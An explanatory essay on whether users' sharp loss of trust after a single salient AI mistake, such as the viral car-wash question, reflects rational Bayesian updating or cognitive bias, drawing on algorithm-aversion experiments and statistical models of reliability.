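# Heavy Trust Loss After Salient AI Errors: Rational Updating or Bias?

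## What one error can tell a user about a machine

Researchers have long studied how people lose trust in machines after an error. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Their trust in the automatic pumps rose gradually as they worked and dropped sharply both times a pump failed. The issue now arises with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially chat assistants. Researchers disagree about whether a heavy loss of trust after one mistake is a sensible response to evidence or an error of judgment.

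Suppose an assistant has drafted a user's letters and checked her spreadsheets for several weeks, with no mistake that she noticed. She then asks it a question that spread on social media in February 2026. She wants to wash her car and the car wash is 50 metres away, so should she walk or drive? The assistant recommends walking because the distance is short. Even a child could see that she needs to bring the car. She closes the program and goes back to doing the work herself.

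Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that all four assistants in the original car wash post recommended walking, and that only five of 53 models in a follow-up test answered correctly every time. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI is not very intelligent, while defenders blamed the wording of the question.

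The user may have discovered a weakness that weeks of good work had concealed, or she may have let one memorable event outweigh a long record. Which is true depends on whether the mistake was merely *salient*, meaning that it stands out and sticks in the memory, or also *diagnostic*, meaning that an unreliable system is much more likely to make it than a reliable one.

### Belief, trust and reliance

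To judge whether the user overreacted, we must first choose which reaction to measure. Her *belief* is the probability she gives to the assistant getting the next task of a given kind right, and the assistant's *reliability* is the true value of that probability. Her *trust* is a broader feeling that the assistant will perform. Her *reliance* is what she does with its output. In Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, beliefs feed an attitude (trust), which shapes an intention, which becomes behaviour (reliance) if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts a machine may still leave it off because she has no time to engage it.

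Other researchers use the word "trust" for a different link. *Trust Us* compares the field's two most cited definitions. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while the older definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats it as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on AI advisors, keeps the older definition. In the model that *Trust Us* proposes, a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. A user could therefore think as well of her assistant as before but be less willing to depend on it, only because the stakes had gone up.

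Stated trust and actual reliance can differ in practice. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing its hallucinations and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily because it was always available and asking it carried no social risk. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and argue that trust ratings do not measure whether people accept right advice and reject wrong advice.

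Reliance is also often all or nothing. If the user thought her assistant was right 95% of the time and now thinks 90%, and a colleague who is right 93% of the time will do the same work, she should switch completely. A five-point drop in her estimate is enough to end her reliance, so her quitting is weak evidence of how far the estimate fell.

### The strength of a piece of evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a belief should change. Its simplest version uses odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. In this form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, the rule is a single multiplication:

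> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is what a person believes before an observation, and the posterior is what she should believe after it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false, and it does not depend on what anyone believed beforehand.

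Suppose that a flawed assistant fails a certain easy question 20% of the time and a sound one fails it 1% of the time. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of a flaw, but the probability of a flaw also depends on the base rate, which is the share of assistants that are flawed. If 1 assistant in 100 is flawed, a failure changes the odds of a flaw from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99. The probability rises from 1% to about 17%, so the user should still think that her assistant is probably sound. If 1 assistant in 10 is flawed, the odds change from 1 to 9 to 20 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to about 69%, so she should think that it is probably flawed. The error is equally strong evidence in both cases, but two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from it if they start from different base rates.

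The formula does not include how embarrassing a mistake looks. Suppose that nine in ten sound assistants of early 2026 would have failed the car-wash question, which is plausible given the follow-up test. A flawed assistant can fail at most 100% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1. The user would learn almost nothing from the failure about whether her assistant was worse than the others. She could still learn something about all of them if she had assumed that no such system would fail a question like this.

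Which flaw the user infers also matters. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions of this type, each with an impossible premise buried under numbers that invite calculation. The best of 12 models avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. They selected questions on which models fail, so this figure does not estimate everyday error rates. They then removed the misleading framing from cases where a model had gone along with the impossible task, and the model could often supply the fact it had failed to apply. The error is poor evidence that an assistant lacks the knowledge and better evidence that it sometimes fails to use it.

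Right answers can be uninformative for the same reason. A model that favours driving in every walk-or-drive question gets the car wash question right without taking the car into account. Li and colleagues therefore paired each scenario with a near-identical one in which the hidden condition no longer applied. In the car wash example, the equivalent would be a user going there to buy a gift card. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option in nearly every trial where that option was correct, but also in 18% of trials where it was not, compared with 10% for human raters. A research scientist at IBM explained that models had since learned the car wash question from the web, so passing it now proves little.

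### Counting successes and failures

A user usually has a rough estimate of a machine's reliability, such as "right 95% of the time", and some degree of confidence in it, rather than a belief that the machine is either flawed or sound. The Beta-binomial model represents both the estimate and the confidence with two numbers, α and β, which act as counts of imagined successes and failures. Her estimate is α/(α + β), and her confidence in it depends on α + β, the total number of imagined trials.

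The model applies Bayes' rule to every possible value of the machine's reliability. If the true reliability is r, the probability of a success is r and the probability of a failure is 1 − r. The prior is a Beta distribution, which gives each value of r a weight proportional to r^(α−1) × (1 − r)^(β−1). Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by r after a success, which adds 1 to α, and by 1 − r after a failure, which adds 1 to β.

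Suppose a user expects the machine to be right 95% of the time, and her prior is worth 20 trials, with 19 successes and 1 failure. She would have the same prior if she had started with one imagined success and one imagined failure and then seen 18 right answers in a row.

- After one more failure her estimate is 19/21, or 90.5%.
- After one more success it is 20/21, or 95.2%.

The failure lowers her estimate by 4.5 points, and the success raises it by 0.24. The loss is 19 times the gain, although she gives each event the same weight. In general the ratio of loss to gain is α/β, so it is larger for a machine with a better reputation. The steps have to be unequal because she expects 19 successes for every failure. If they were equal, her estimate would drift upward on average even when the machine performed exactly as she expected. After the failure, it would take 19 right answers in a row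 to bring her estimate back to 95%.

This is why the familiar observation that trust falls faster than it rises does not by itself show bias. The size of the fall is another matter, and it depends on how much experience stands behind the estimate:

| Prior worth | Estimate before | After one failure | After one success | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trials | 95% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 19 |
| 20 trials | 95% | 90.5% | 95.2% | 19 |
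| 200 trials | 95% | 94.5% | 95.02% | 19 |

Some seemingly dramatic drops in trust are close to what users would reach by simply counting a machine's successes and failures. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that average trust in a robot started at 65.3, rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failed one. If those scores are treated as percentage chances of success, the first rise implies a prior worth about two trials, and one failure should then lower the estimate to 57.8. The fit may be partly luck, since trust scores are not probabilities and the robot also displayed a happy face after its success. The fit is worse for a second task, where trust fell by 20.1 points. Counting predicts a drop of about 12, because the estimate now rests on more experience, unless participants treated the new task as a fresh start.

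Yang and colleagues collected many more failures per person. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, answered again, and rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Trust fell by 3.7 to 5.0 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 after a right one. When the participant's own answers were the same, a failure moved trust about three times as far as a success. For someone who has learned the aid's true reliability, counting predicts ratios of 2.3, 4 and 9 for the three aids, so the average asymmetry is no larger than it should be. However, the changes in trust did not vary significantly with the aid's reliability, whereas counting predicts a greater asymmetry for more reliable aids.

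### What would show bias

A loss of trust is biased if it is larger than the evidence supports under a defensible model. The comparison requires an ideal observer, a hypothetical learner who updates by Bayes' rule from stated assumptions. Suppose one error lowers a user's estimate of the machine's accuracy from 95% to 60%. If her prior was worth 20 trials, the ideal observer would need to see nearly 12 failures in a row to lower the estimate that far, so she gave one error the weight of about 12. Her prior may have been weaker, but it would have to be worth less than two trials to justify the drop, which is hard to defend after several weeks of good work by the machine.

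Her better reply is that counting is the wrong model, because it gives every failure the same weight, however easy or hard the task, and assumes a single fixed reliability for tasks of one kind. Neither assumption is safe for a chat assistant. On a broader set of hidden-condition questions, Li and colleagues found that 14 models averaged 84.2% overall but only 61.5% on those where, as at the car wash, an object has to be present. If she instead uses a mixture model, in which the assistant may be one of several types, a single error can justify a much larger drop in her trust than the table shows.

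A large drop in trust therefore can't be called biased until the assumptions behind that judgment are stated. Some tests avoid this problem because they do not depend on the prior. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, let a success add one weight to α and a failure add a different weight to β, then fitted both weights to the trust ratings of 39 people who worked with threat-detecting drones for 100 trials. For most of them, the failure weight was larger. This asymmetry is in addition to the one that counting alone produces, and it does not fade with experience. With Guo and Yang's illustrative weights of 50 for a failure and 20 for a success, trust in a machine that is right 90% of the time settles at 78%. The finding shows a biased belief only if the ratings measure how reliable people believe the machine is. Someone who minds failures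 more than she values successes might report lower trust while estimating the error rate accurately.

A cleaner test keeps the machine's error the same and varies something that carries no information about the machine. Yang and colleagues looked at trials in which the participant first chose the right picture and the aid then recommended the wrong one. On a 100-point scale, participants lowered their trust by an average of 3.7 points when they kept their own answer and 5.0 when they followed the aid and got the trial wrong. The aid made the same kind of error in both cases. If anything, people probably gave up their own answer on the harder pictures, where a mistake by the aid should count less against it. The extra drop of a little over a point is outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out.

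Two other habits of judgment might make a user lose more trust than the evidence supports, which is one possible cause of *algorithm aversion* (choosing a human over a better-performing algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err). Availability is the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The user at the car wash would show it if she thought mistakes were frequent because this one was so easy to recall. Base-rate neglect is the tendency to judge a case by its striking details and give too little weight to how often such things happen overall. She would show this if she concluded that her assistant was probably flawed without asking how many assistants are.

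## The case that the loss of trust is a bias

Those who think people overreact to machine errors point out that every forecaster makes mistakes, so a mistake is a reason to abandon one only if the alternative makes fewer. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies in which algorithms predicted health and behaviour 10% better than people did on average. Someone who abandons an algorithm after seeing it err may therefore be switching to a less accurate forecaster.

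Dietvorst and colleagues argue that seeing an algorithm err is one of the main causes of algorithm aversion. They give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. She will probably go on trusting her own judgment, but if her satellite navigation had chosen the detour, she might hesitate to use it again. Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean any forecasting formula based on evidence, and their experiments used a statistical model, not a chat assistant.

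### Betting on a model after watching it err

In the first of their five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read a few facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the percentile the student later reached among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that made the same prediction from the same facts. Before starting on ten new applicants, each participant had to choose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on all ten. They earned $1 for each chosen forecast that was within 5 percentiles of the truth.

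The researchers varied what people saw before they placed this bet. A control group saw nothing. A second group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result of each. A third group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, and a fourth group saw both their own forecasts and the model's. Collins counted the bets again from the original data in *An example data analysis*. The table compares those counts with the participants' later estimates of how often each forecaster would be within 5 percentiles of the true result.

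| What participants had seen | Bet on the model | Estimated hit rate, model | Estimated hit rate, self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Their own forecasts | 63% | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| The model's forecasts | 26% | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 23% | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| *Actual hit rate* | | *17.8%* | *13.8%* |

About two in three people bet on the model if they had never seen it perform, compared with about one in four if they had. Seeing their own mistakes did not make them more likely to bet on it. In the group that saw both the model's forecasts and their own, 61 of the 90 participants had seen the model make smaller errors than they did, but the published test statistics imply that only 19 of those 61 bet on it. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own.

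The other four experiments tested how far the result extends. In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and the aversion appeared under three payment rules. In Studies 3a and 3b, which were run online with 410 and 1,036 participants, the task was to rank American states by their number of departing airline passengers, which the model did far better than people. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so their pride was not at stake.

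The next table compares the four experiments that had a control group. The last column gives the difference between people who had not seen the model forecast and people who had seen both forecasters. For Studies 3a, 3b and 4, this difference is estimated from the published test statistics.

| Study | Extra error in the human forecasts | Saw the model do better | Fall in share betting on the model |
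|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (students, self or model) | 15% | 68% | 41 points |
| 4 (students, another person or model) | 15% | 67% | about 23 points |
| 3a (airlines, self or model) | 97% | 93% | about 13 points |
| 3b (airlines, self or model) | 90% | 90% | about 15 points |

The direction was the same each time, but the fall was smallest where the model's lead was easiest to see. In Study 3a, it was no longer statistically significant among people who had seen the model perform better. This pattern fits the idea that people were paying some attention to relative accuracy, but it is only suggestive because the studies also differed in their participants and stakes.

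*Algorithm Correction Appreciation* (Sun, 2020) found the aversion again in a study of 476 people who predicted the incomes of American residents. But trust recovered when both the people and the algorithm could learn from their errors.

### Why people might overreact

The loss of trust could come from availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this bias in 1973 by reading out lists of names. When a list contained 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, most listeners said it contained more women, because the famous names were easier to recall. A machine's blunders could also be easier to recall than its correct answers, which are alike and quickly forgotten. A user who estimates the error rate from memory would then overestimate it.

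The 2015 experiments offer only indirect support for this. Participants in Study 3b who had watched the model thought it more likely to make "a really bad estimate" than those who had not (4.4 against 3.8 on a nine-point scale). But the researchers never asked participants what they remembered, and if the model does make bad estimates, watching it should raise that rating.

Alternatively, people may remember the record but leave it out of their judgment, which is a form of base-rate neglect. Across the five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet they were still less likely to bet on it than people who had seen none of its forecasts. But people cannot be ignoring the record completely, because then they would react to an error in the same way whether it came on the first day or after months of good service. In two experiments by Kim, Yang and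 Zhang (2023), reported in *When Algorithms Err*, the effect of a substantial error on reliance depended on whether it came early or late.

The third explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so an error stands out and overturns that belief. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that people at first considered an automated aid reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err.

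Unlike the other two explanations, this one places the mistake in what the user believed before she saw an error. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to the idea that a machine never errs and a 20% chance to the idea that it is right 70% of the time. Her estimate of its reliability is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 70%, or 94%. A single error rules out the first idea, and her estimate falls to 70%. She has applied Bayes' rule correctly to a foolish prior, so the remedy is to tell her the error rate before she starts.

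Participants in the control group of Study 3b did expect too much of the model. They thought it would rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right, when its true score was 6.0. But they also expected to get 16.7 exactly right themselves and would have managed 2.2. They overestimated the model by a factor of five and themselves by a factor of nearly eight, so their inflated expectations were not limited to machines.

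### The complaint in law and policy

Legal scholars have extended the argument from laboratory studies to public decisions. In *Robophobia*, Andrew Keane Woods describes a bias against robots, algorithms and other nonhuman decision-makers. He writes that "we tolerate enormous risk from our fellow humans but almost none from machines". In his view, regulators should ask whether a machine does the job better than the current method, and finding a flaw in it does not settle this.

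Woods's main example is the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The crash made international news, and the state's governor shut the programme down. Human drivers killed 1,010 people on Arizona's roads that same year, and the governor announced no change of policy. Woods adds that people attend more to sensational crash reports than to safety statistics, which is availability bias and base-rate neglect.

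The comparison is weak because it uses a count, 1,010, rather than a rate per mile. Human drivers covered vastly more miles in Arizona than Uber's test fleet did, so Uber's one death could still mean a higher death rate. Woods does give rates for Tesla, which reported one accident per 3.34 million miles with its semi-autonomous features on, against one crash per 492,000 miles for American drivers generally. But drivers may use those features mainly where driving is easy, and Woods acknowledges that no data compare all self-driving cars with all human drivers. These problems don't refute his principle that the alternative's record matters as much as the machine's, but the Arizona case does not show that the governor violated it.

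Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, make the case more cautiously. They list "asymmetrical forgiveness", a larger negative reaction to an algorithm's error than to a person's, as one of several causes of aversion. People accept that a good doctor or lawyer will sometimes be wrong, and are more willing to go back to one who gave them bad advice than to an algorithm that gave the same advice. This matters in practice because agencies already use algorithms in tax enforcement, courts may use them in bail decisions, and the public may resist even the accurate ones.

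In Sunstein and Gaffe's view, preferring a person to an algorithm appears to be a serious mistake when the algorithm is more accurate. It may or may not be a mistake when nobody knows which is more accurate, and it is not one when people are more accurate. They also suggest that people sometimes forgive human errors only because they have to keep relying on humans. For example, a patient whose doctor misdiagnosed her will still need a doctor the next time she is ill.

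People have judged an algorithm more harshly than a person for identical errors. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) told 594 people about a college that tested its admissions process on past applicants. The process missed 16 of the 30 students who had gone on to fail. Some participants read that an admissions officer had made these errors, and others that an algorithm had. When human officers were the usual choice at such colleges, the algorithm's errors scored 5.01 and the officer's 4.23 on a six-point scale combining seriousness and concern. When algorithms were the usual choice, the scores were 4.91 and 4.60, which reduced the gap by more than half.

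Tariq and colleagues conclude that people are partly reacting against whichever option is unfamiliar. That would be a bias, but in their scenario the usual method had been in place for ten years and 85% of the sector relied on it, which a reasonable person could take as evidence that it works. The study also measured ratings of seriousness, not estimates of reliability.

### Was the loss of confidence a correction?

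The first table suggests that participants in the 2015 experiments still overestimated the model after seeing its forecasts, whereas treating their bets as evidence of a bias requires assuming that they underestimated it. Participants who had seen nothing believed that the model would hit the target 46.5% of the time. Its true rate was 17.8%, so anyone who watched 15 forecasts would have seen it succeed about three times. Their estimates had to fall to be accurate, but they remained well above the true rate, at 28.2% for those who saw only the model and 36.7% for those who saw both forecasters.

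In the counting model from the previous section, a participant who starts with an estimate of 46.5% and then sees 15 forecasts with a hit rate of 17.8% will end at 28.2% if her prior is worth between eight and nine trials, and at 36.7% if it is worth about 29. Neither weight is unreasonable for a forecasting model that she knows only from a short description. On this measure, people who saw the model err became better at estimating its accuracy, and if anything they still trusted it too much.

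People who saw only the model's results made a different mistake. They learned that the model rarely came within 5 percentiles, and they should have inferred that the task was very hard and that they would do badly at it too. But their estimate of their own hit rate barely moved, so they believed they were better than the model and bet accordingly. People who saw only their own results made the same mistake in reverse. They lowered their estimate of their own hit rate by ten points and didn't change their estimate of the model's. This error is a bias, but not one against machines, because both groups blamed the forecaster they had watched and overlooked the difficulty of the task.

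Another measure in Study 3b does show people judging the model too harshly. Participants estimated how many ranks the model's forecasts and their own would be off by on average. Those who had seen neither forecaster perform estimated 5.1 ranks for the model, and those who had seen both estimated 6.5. The model's actual average error in the practice round the second group had just watched was 4.4 ranks. That group's estimate of their own average error, 8.3 ranks, was almost exactly right. Watching the model had made their estimate of its error less accurate, and they perceived less than half of its real advantage over them.

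Correction cannot explain that result, but the result has two weaknesses. The same participants expected the model to rank 15.8 states perfectly, more than twice its true score, so they were too harsh on one measure and too generous on another. They also answered all the belief questions after the bet, and some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice.

The clearer anomaly is a mismatch between what people believed and which forecaster they relied on. In the first experiment, people who had seen both forecasters still expected the model to hit the target about five percentage points more often than they would, on average, yet 77% of them bet on themselves. Confidence ratings from all five experiments show that most people with equal confidence in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had watched the model perform. This makes it less likely that the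 mismatch is entirely an effect of averaging a few people who strongly favored the model with many who doubted it.

Some participants may have preferred to do the task themselves. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that people can value making their own choices even when they expect to choose less well, and in the first experiment doing so cost them 40 cents on average. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up by the 2015 team, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A wish for control explains this more easily than a low opinion of the algorithm does. At work, people may also be protecting their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows in an economic model that people may avoid an algorithm because following it would signal that they have little ability.

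Study 4 limits how much these motives can explain. Its participants chose between the model and a stranger, so they had no forecasts of their own to protect and no control to gain. Bets on the model still fell, by roughly half as much as in the first experiment. These participants were also choosing the less accurate forecaster, which a desire for control does not explain.

### When people are told the error rates

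If people abandon machines because machine errors bother them more than human errors, they should do so even when a human has made equally large errors. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022), a study published by MIT, tested this. Participants learned how large a forecaster's previous error had been and then chose between an AI and a human. In the 2022 version, their aversion to the AI shrank and eventually disappeared as the AI's error got smaller or the human's got larger. A later version added a condition with equal errors, in which participants did not abandon the AI.

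The study also distinguishes between an AI doing worse than people expected of it and doing worse than they would expect of a human. Participants turned away from the AI only in the second case. This counts against the expectation of perfection as the main cause, because people who reject an AI for being imperfect should do so whenever it does worse than they expected. The study's explanation is that participants were "quite rationally updating the relative competence" of the two forecasters.

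That reading claims a little more than the result supports. Choosing the forecaster with the smaller error shows that people update in the right direction, but they could still be changing their estimates by far too much. The procedure also removed much of what might cause a bias. The stated error summarized the record, so participants didn't have to recall examples or work out an average from a series of hits and misses, as participants in the 2015 experiments had to. The two sets of results are compatible if people use an error rate sensibly when they are given one but estimate it poorly from experience.

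Users of chat assistants are usually in the second position. Nobody gives them an accuracy figure for their kind of work, and they learn about the assistant one answer at a time.

### One decision or many

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who choose once. Lin, Kim and Tong (2026), in *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, instead studied 221,000 insulin dosing decisions by patients who could follow an algorithm's recommended dose or set their own. Patients used the algorithm less after it made a mistake, but this drop was smaller than the increase after they made a mistake themselves. The 2015 account predicts the opposite, that patients would react more strongly to the algorithm's mistakes than to their own.

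These field data have other possible explanations. The patients decided when to follow the algorithm, and they may have made their own mistakes on difficult days when they would have sought its help anyway. People who strongly distrust such algorithms may never have started using one. Lin and colleagues therefore ran a controlled laboratory experiment and found both patterns. The asymmetry favoured humans when participants made a single decision, as in 2015, but favoured the algorithm when they decided repeatedly.

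One plausible reason is that people who make repeated decisions can see how well they do without the algorithm. Participants in the first 2015 experiment committed to ten forecasts at once and received no further feedback until the end. A patient who takes over from the algorithm soon sees how her own doses affect her blood sugar, and if they work badly she can return to the algorithm, correcting what may have been an early overreaction.

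Like the patient, the user who closed her assistant after the car wash answer can return to the program at any time, and she will have work to do tomorrow. But she will learn less from doing without it. A blood test shows when a dose is wrong, whereas she may never notice a mistake in a letter she wrote herself. If she doesn't see her own errors, the assistant's will keep looking worse by comparison.

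### What survives of the 2015 claim

The claim of bias is about how people react to an algorithm's errors, not whether they dislike algorithms from the start. Most participants who had seen no forecasts from the model bet on it, and other researchers have found similar openness. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) did not replicate the finding that people generally use human advice more than automated advice. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes earlier work on logic problems in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from a computerised expert system, and kept that preference after seeing the system err.

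The 2015 result is secure as a finding about behaviour under limited conditions. People who must choose once, after seeing an algorithm make ordinary errors, often reject it for a worse forecaster and lose money, even when the alternative is a stranger. Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation, that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake, is less secure. Their participants never saw the two make the same mistake. They also began with higher expectations of the algorithm, so even an unbiased observer would have lowered their opinion of it more.

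The experiments also differ from the car wash case. Participants saw 10 or 15 forecasts in a row from a model that was usually somewhat wrong, missing by about 23 percentiles on average in the student task. None of them had relied on a machine for weeks before watching it fail at something a child could do. Extending the result to a single vivid mistake is therefore an inference, and the 2015 team did not measure availability, the mechanism that would best support it.

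*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Participants sometimes received an AI recommendation that contradicted something they were almost sure of, and they barely changed their opinion. On the next task, they revised their beliefs in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Differences between participants may explain more of this gap than the mistake does, because these events were concentrated among people who rarely revised their beliefs anyway, and the evidence was mixed once the analysis controlled for other factors.

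## The case that failing an easy task reveals low ability

Dietvorst and colleagues did not sort their forecasting tasks by difficulty, but the user who closed her assistant after the car wash answer cared most that the question was easy enough for a child to get right. Similarly, a teacher learns little when a new pupil fails a hard geometry problem, because most pupils fail it, but if he can't add 7 and 5, she expects him to struggle with the rest of the syllabus.

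Examiners have a mathematical version of this argument. If its assumptions hold, a single failure on an easy task can justify a very large loss of trust.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is the branch of statistics that examiners use to score tests such as the GRE, an American exam for graduate school admission. It gives each test taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and puts both on the same scale. The chance of a right answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The simplest version is the Rasch model:

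> P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of success depends only on the gap between the test taker's ability and the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is one point higher, it is 73%, and if ability is four points higher, it is 98%.

Suppose an assistant is either strong (ability 2) or weak (ability −1), and its user initially thinks there is a 20% chance that it is weak. The table shows how a single failure changes that probability under Bayes' rule.

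| Task failed | Strong system fails | Weak system fails | Likelihood ratio for "weak" | Probability of "weak" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty −2) | 1.8% | 26.9% | 15.0 | 79% |
| Medium (difficulty 0) | 11.9% | 73.1% | 6.1 | 61% |
| Hard (difficulty 2) | 50.0% | 95.3% | 1.9 | 32% |

Even the weak system gets most easy tasks right, but the strong system almost never fails one, so a failure is strong evidence of weakness. Failing a hard task is weaker evidence because both systems often do.

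The easy failure should also lower the user's expectations for other tasks. Before it, she would give the assistant a 76% chance of succeeding at a medium task. Afterwards she should give it 40%, or 68% if the failed task had been hard instead. In the counting model, which ignores difficulty, one failure could cause a drop from 76% to 40% only if her prior carried about as much weight as one trial.

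Statisticians call the pattern in the table the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) includes it in a model of how people judge performance. For any two systems of unequal ability, the property requires that the weaker system's failure rate divided by the stronger one's never falls as tasks get easier. It also requires that the stronger system's success rate divided by the weaker one's never falls as tasks get harder. A failure is therefore most informative about ability on an easy task, and a success is most informative on a hard one.

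In the Rasch model, the failure ratio is (1 + e^(s − d)) / (1 + e^(w − d)), where s and w are the abilities of the strong and weak systems and d is the difficulty of the task. The ratio is close to 1 for a nearly impossible task and approaches e^(s − w) as the task becomes trivial. In the example that limit is e³, or about 20, so a single failure, however foolish it looks, can multiply the odds that the system is weak by at most about 20.

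### Easy for whom?

The user can judge how hard a task is for people, but not how hard it is for the machine. The table assumes that the two are the same. Dreyfuss and Raux represent this assumption with a number λ between 0 and 1:

> perceived machine difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true machine difficulty

A user with a λ of 1 judges the machine entirely by human standards. They call this habit *human projection*.

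Now suppose that how hard a task is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for the machine. Any task, whether people find it easy or hard, has an equal chance of having a difficulty of −2 or 2 for the machine. A strong system then fails 25.9% of tasks of either kind, and a weak one fails 61.1%. The likelihood ratio is about 2.4, so a failure raises the probability that the assistant is weak from 20% to 37%. The failure is still evidence of low ability, but it is no stronger when people find the task easy.

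In practice, the human label may be right some of the time. The next table shows what one failure implies as the label becomes less reliable.

| Chance that the human label is right for the machine | Likelihood ratio, task people find easy | Probability of "weak" | Likelihood ratio, task people find hard | Probability of "weak" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15.0 | 79% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 90% | 5.1 | 56% | 2.0 | 33% |
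| 75% | 3.2 | 44% | 2.1 | 34% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 37% | 2.4 | 37% |

The argument becomes much weaker if even one in ten easy-looking tasks is actually hard for the machine. The ratio for a failure on an easy-looking task then drops from 15 to 5. A strong system fails half of the tasks that are hard for it and hardly any of the others, so about three-quarters of its failures on easy-looking tasks come from that tenth. An apparently stupid mistake is therefore evidence both that the machine is weak and that the task was harder for it than it looked.

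The argument therefore depends on whether people and machines find the same tasks difficult, which is a factual question and may have different answers for different systems. (Dreyfuss and Raux found no such relationship for a 2023 version of ChatGPT on school mathematics.)

They do not call projection irrational. A person facing an unfamiliar machine may do best to use a model that works for people, particularly since developers often train AI on human data. But she should still allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If she thinks the human label is right three times in four, the car wash answer should take her to 44%, not 79%.

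### One ability or a map of gaps

The ability model also assumes that performance on every task in a domain depends on a single number. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this a fairly weak assumption when the domain is large, because nobody can keep a separate success rate in mind for each task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) drops this assumption. In Gans's model, tasks lie along a line, and the machine has the right answers at scattered points and interpolates between them. For a task between two neighboring points, the expected squared error is the product of the task's distances from the two points, divided by the width of the gap. The error is zero at the points themselves and largest in the middle of a wide gap.

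In this model, a failure suggests that the task fell in a wide gap between known points. Gans scatters these points at random, so each gap's width is independent of the others. If the user already knows how densely the points lie overall, a failure gives her no information about tasks outside that gap. If the assistant fails on an errand, for example, she should stop asking it about errands but keep giving it spreadsheets. If she doesn't know the density, a failure should also lower her estimate of it, and so her trust in the assistant overall.

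Gans uses a bridge to show why such gaps matter more than their simple average would indicate. Half of its spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing it spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Users likewise land in wide gaps more often than in narrow ones, even when the two are equally common. Doubling the number of pylons would cut the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker would still spend 80% of the distance on the longer ones. A much better machine can therefore still fail in surprising ways, which makes such failures weaker evidence that its general ability is low.

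A real assistant probably falls between the two models. The large shortfall that Li and colleagues found on questions where an object has to be present looks more like a gap than low ability across the board, but the user still has to decide how far the gap extends. A spreadsheet can also contain an unstated condition, so "errands" may describe the assistant's failures too narrowly.

### What a success is worth

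Psychologists have found that when people judge one another's ability, failure is often less informative than success. In the 1980s John Skowronski and Donal Carlston proposed that people weigh behaviour by its *cue diagnosticity*, or how well it distinguishes one kind of person from another. Bad behaviour is more diagnostic of honesty, because dishonest people also tell the truth most of the time. Good performance is often more diagnostic of ability, because a brilliant chess player may lose when she is tired, but a poor one can't produce a brilliant game by trying harder.

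*You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* reports a related pattern in people's expectations of others with moderate traits.

 Across their four studies, participants thought a competent person more likely to slip into incompetent behaviour than an incompetent person to behave competently.

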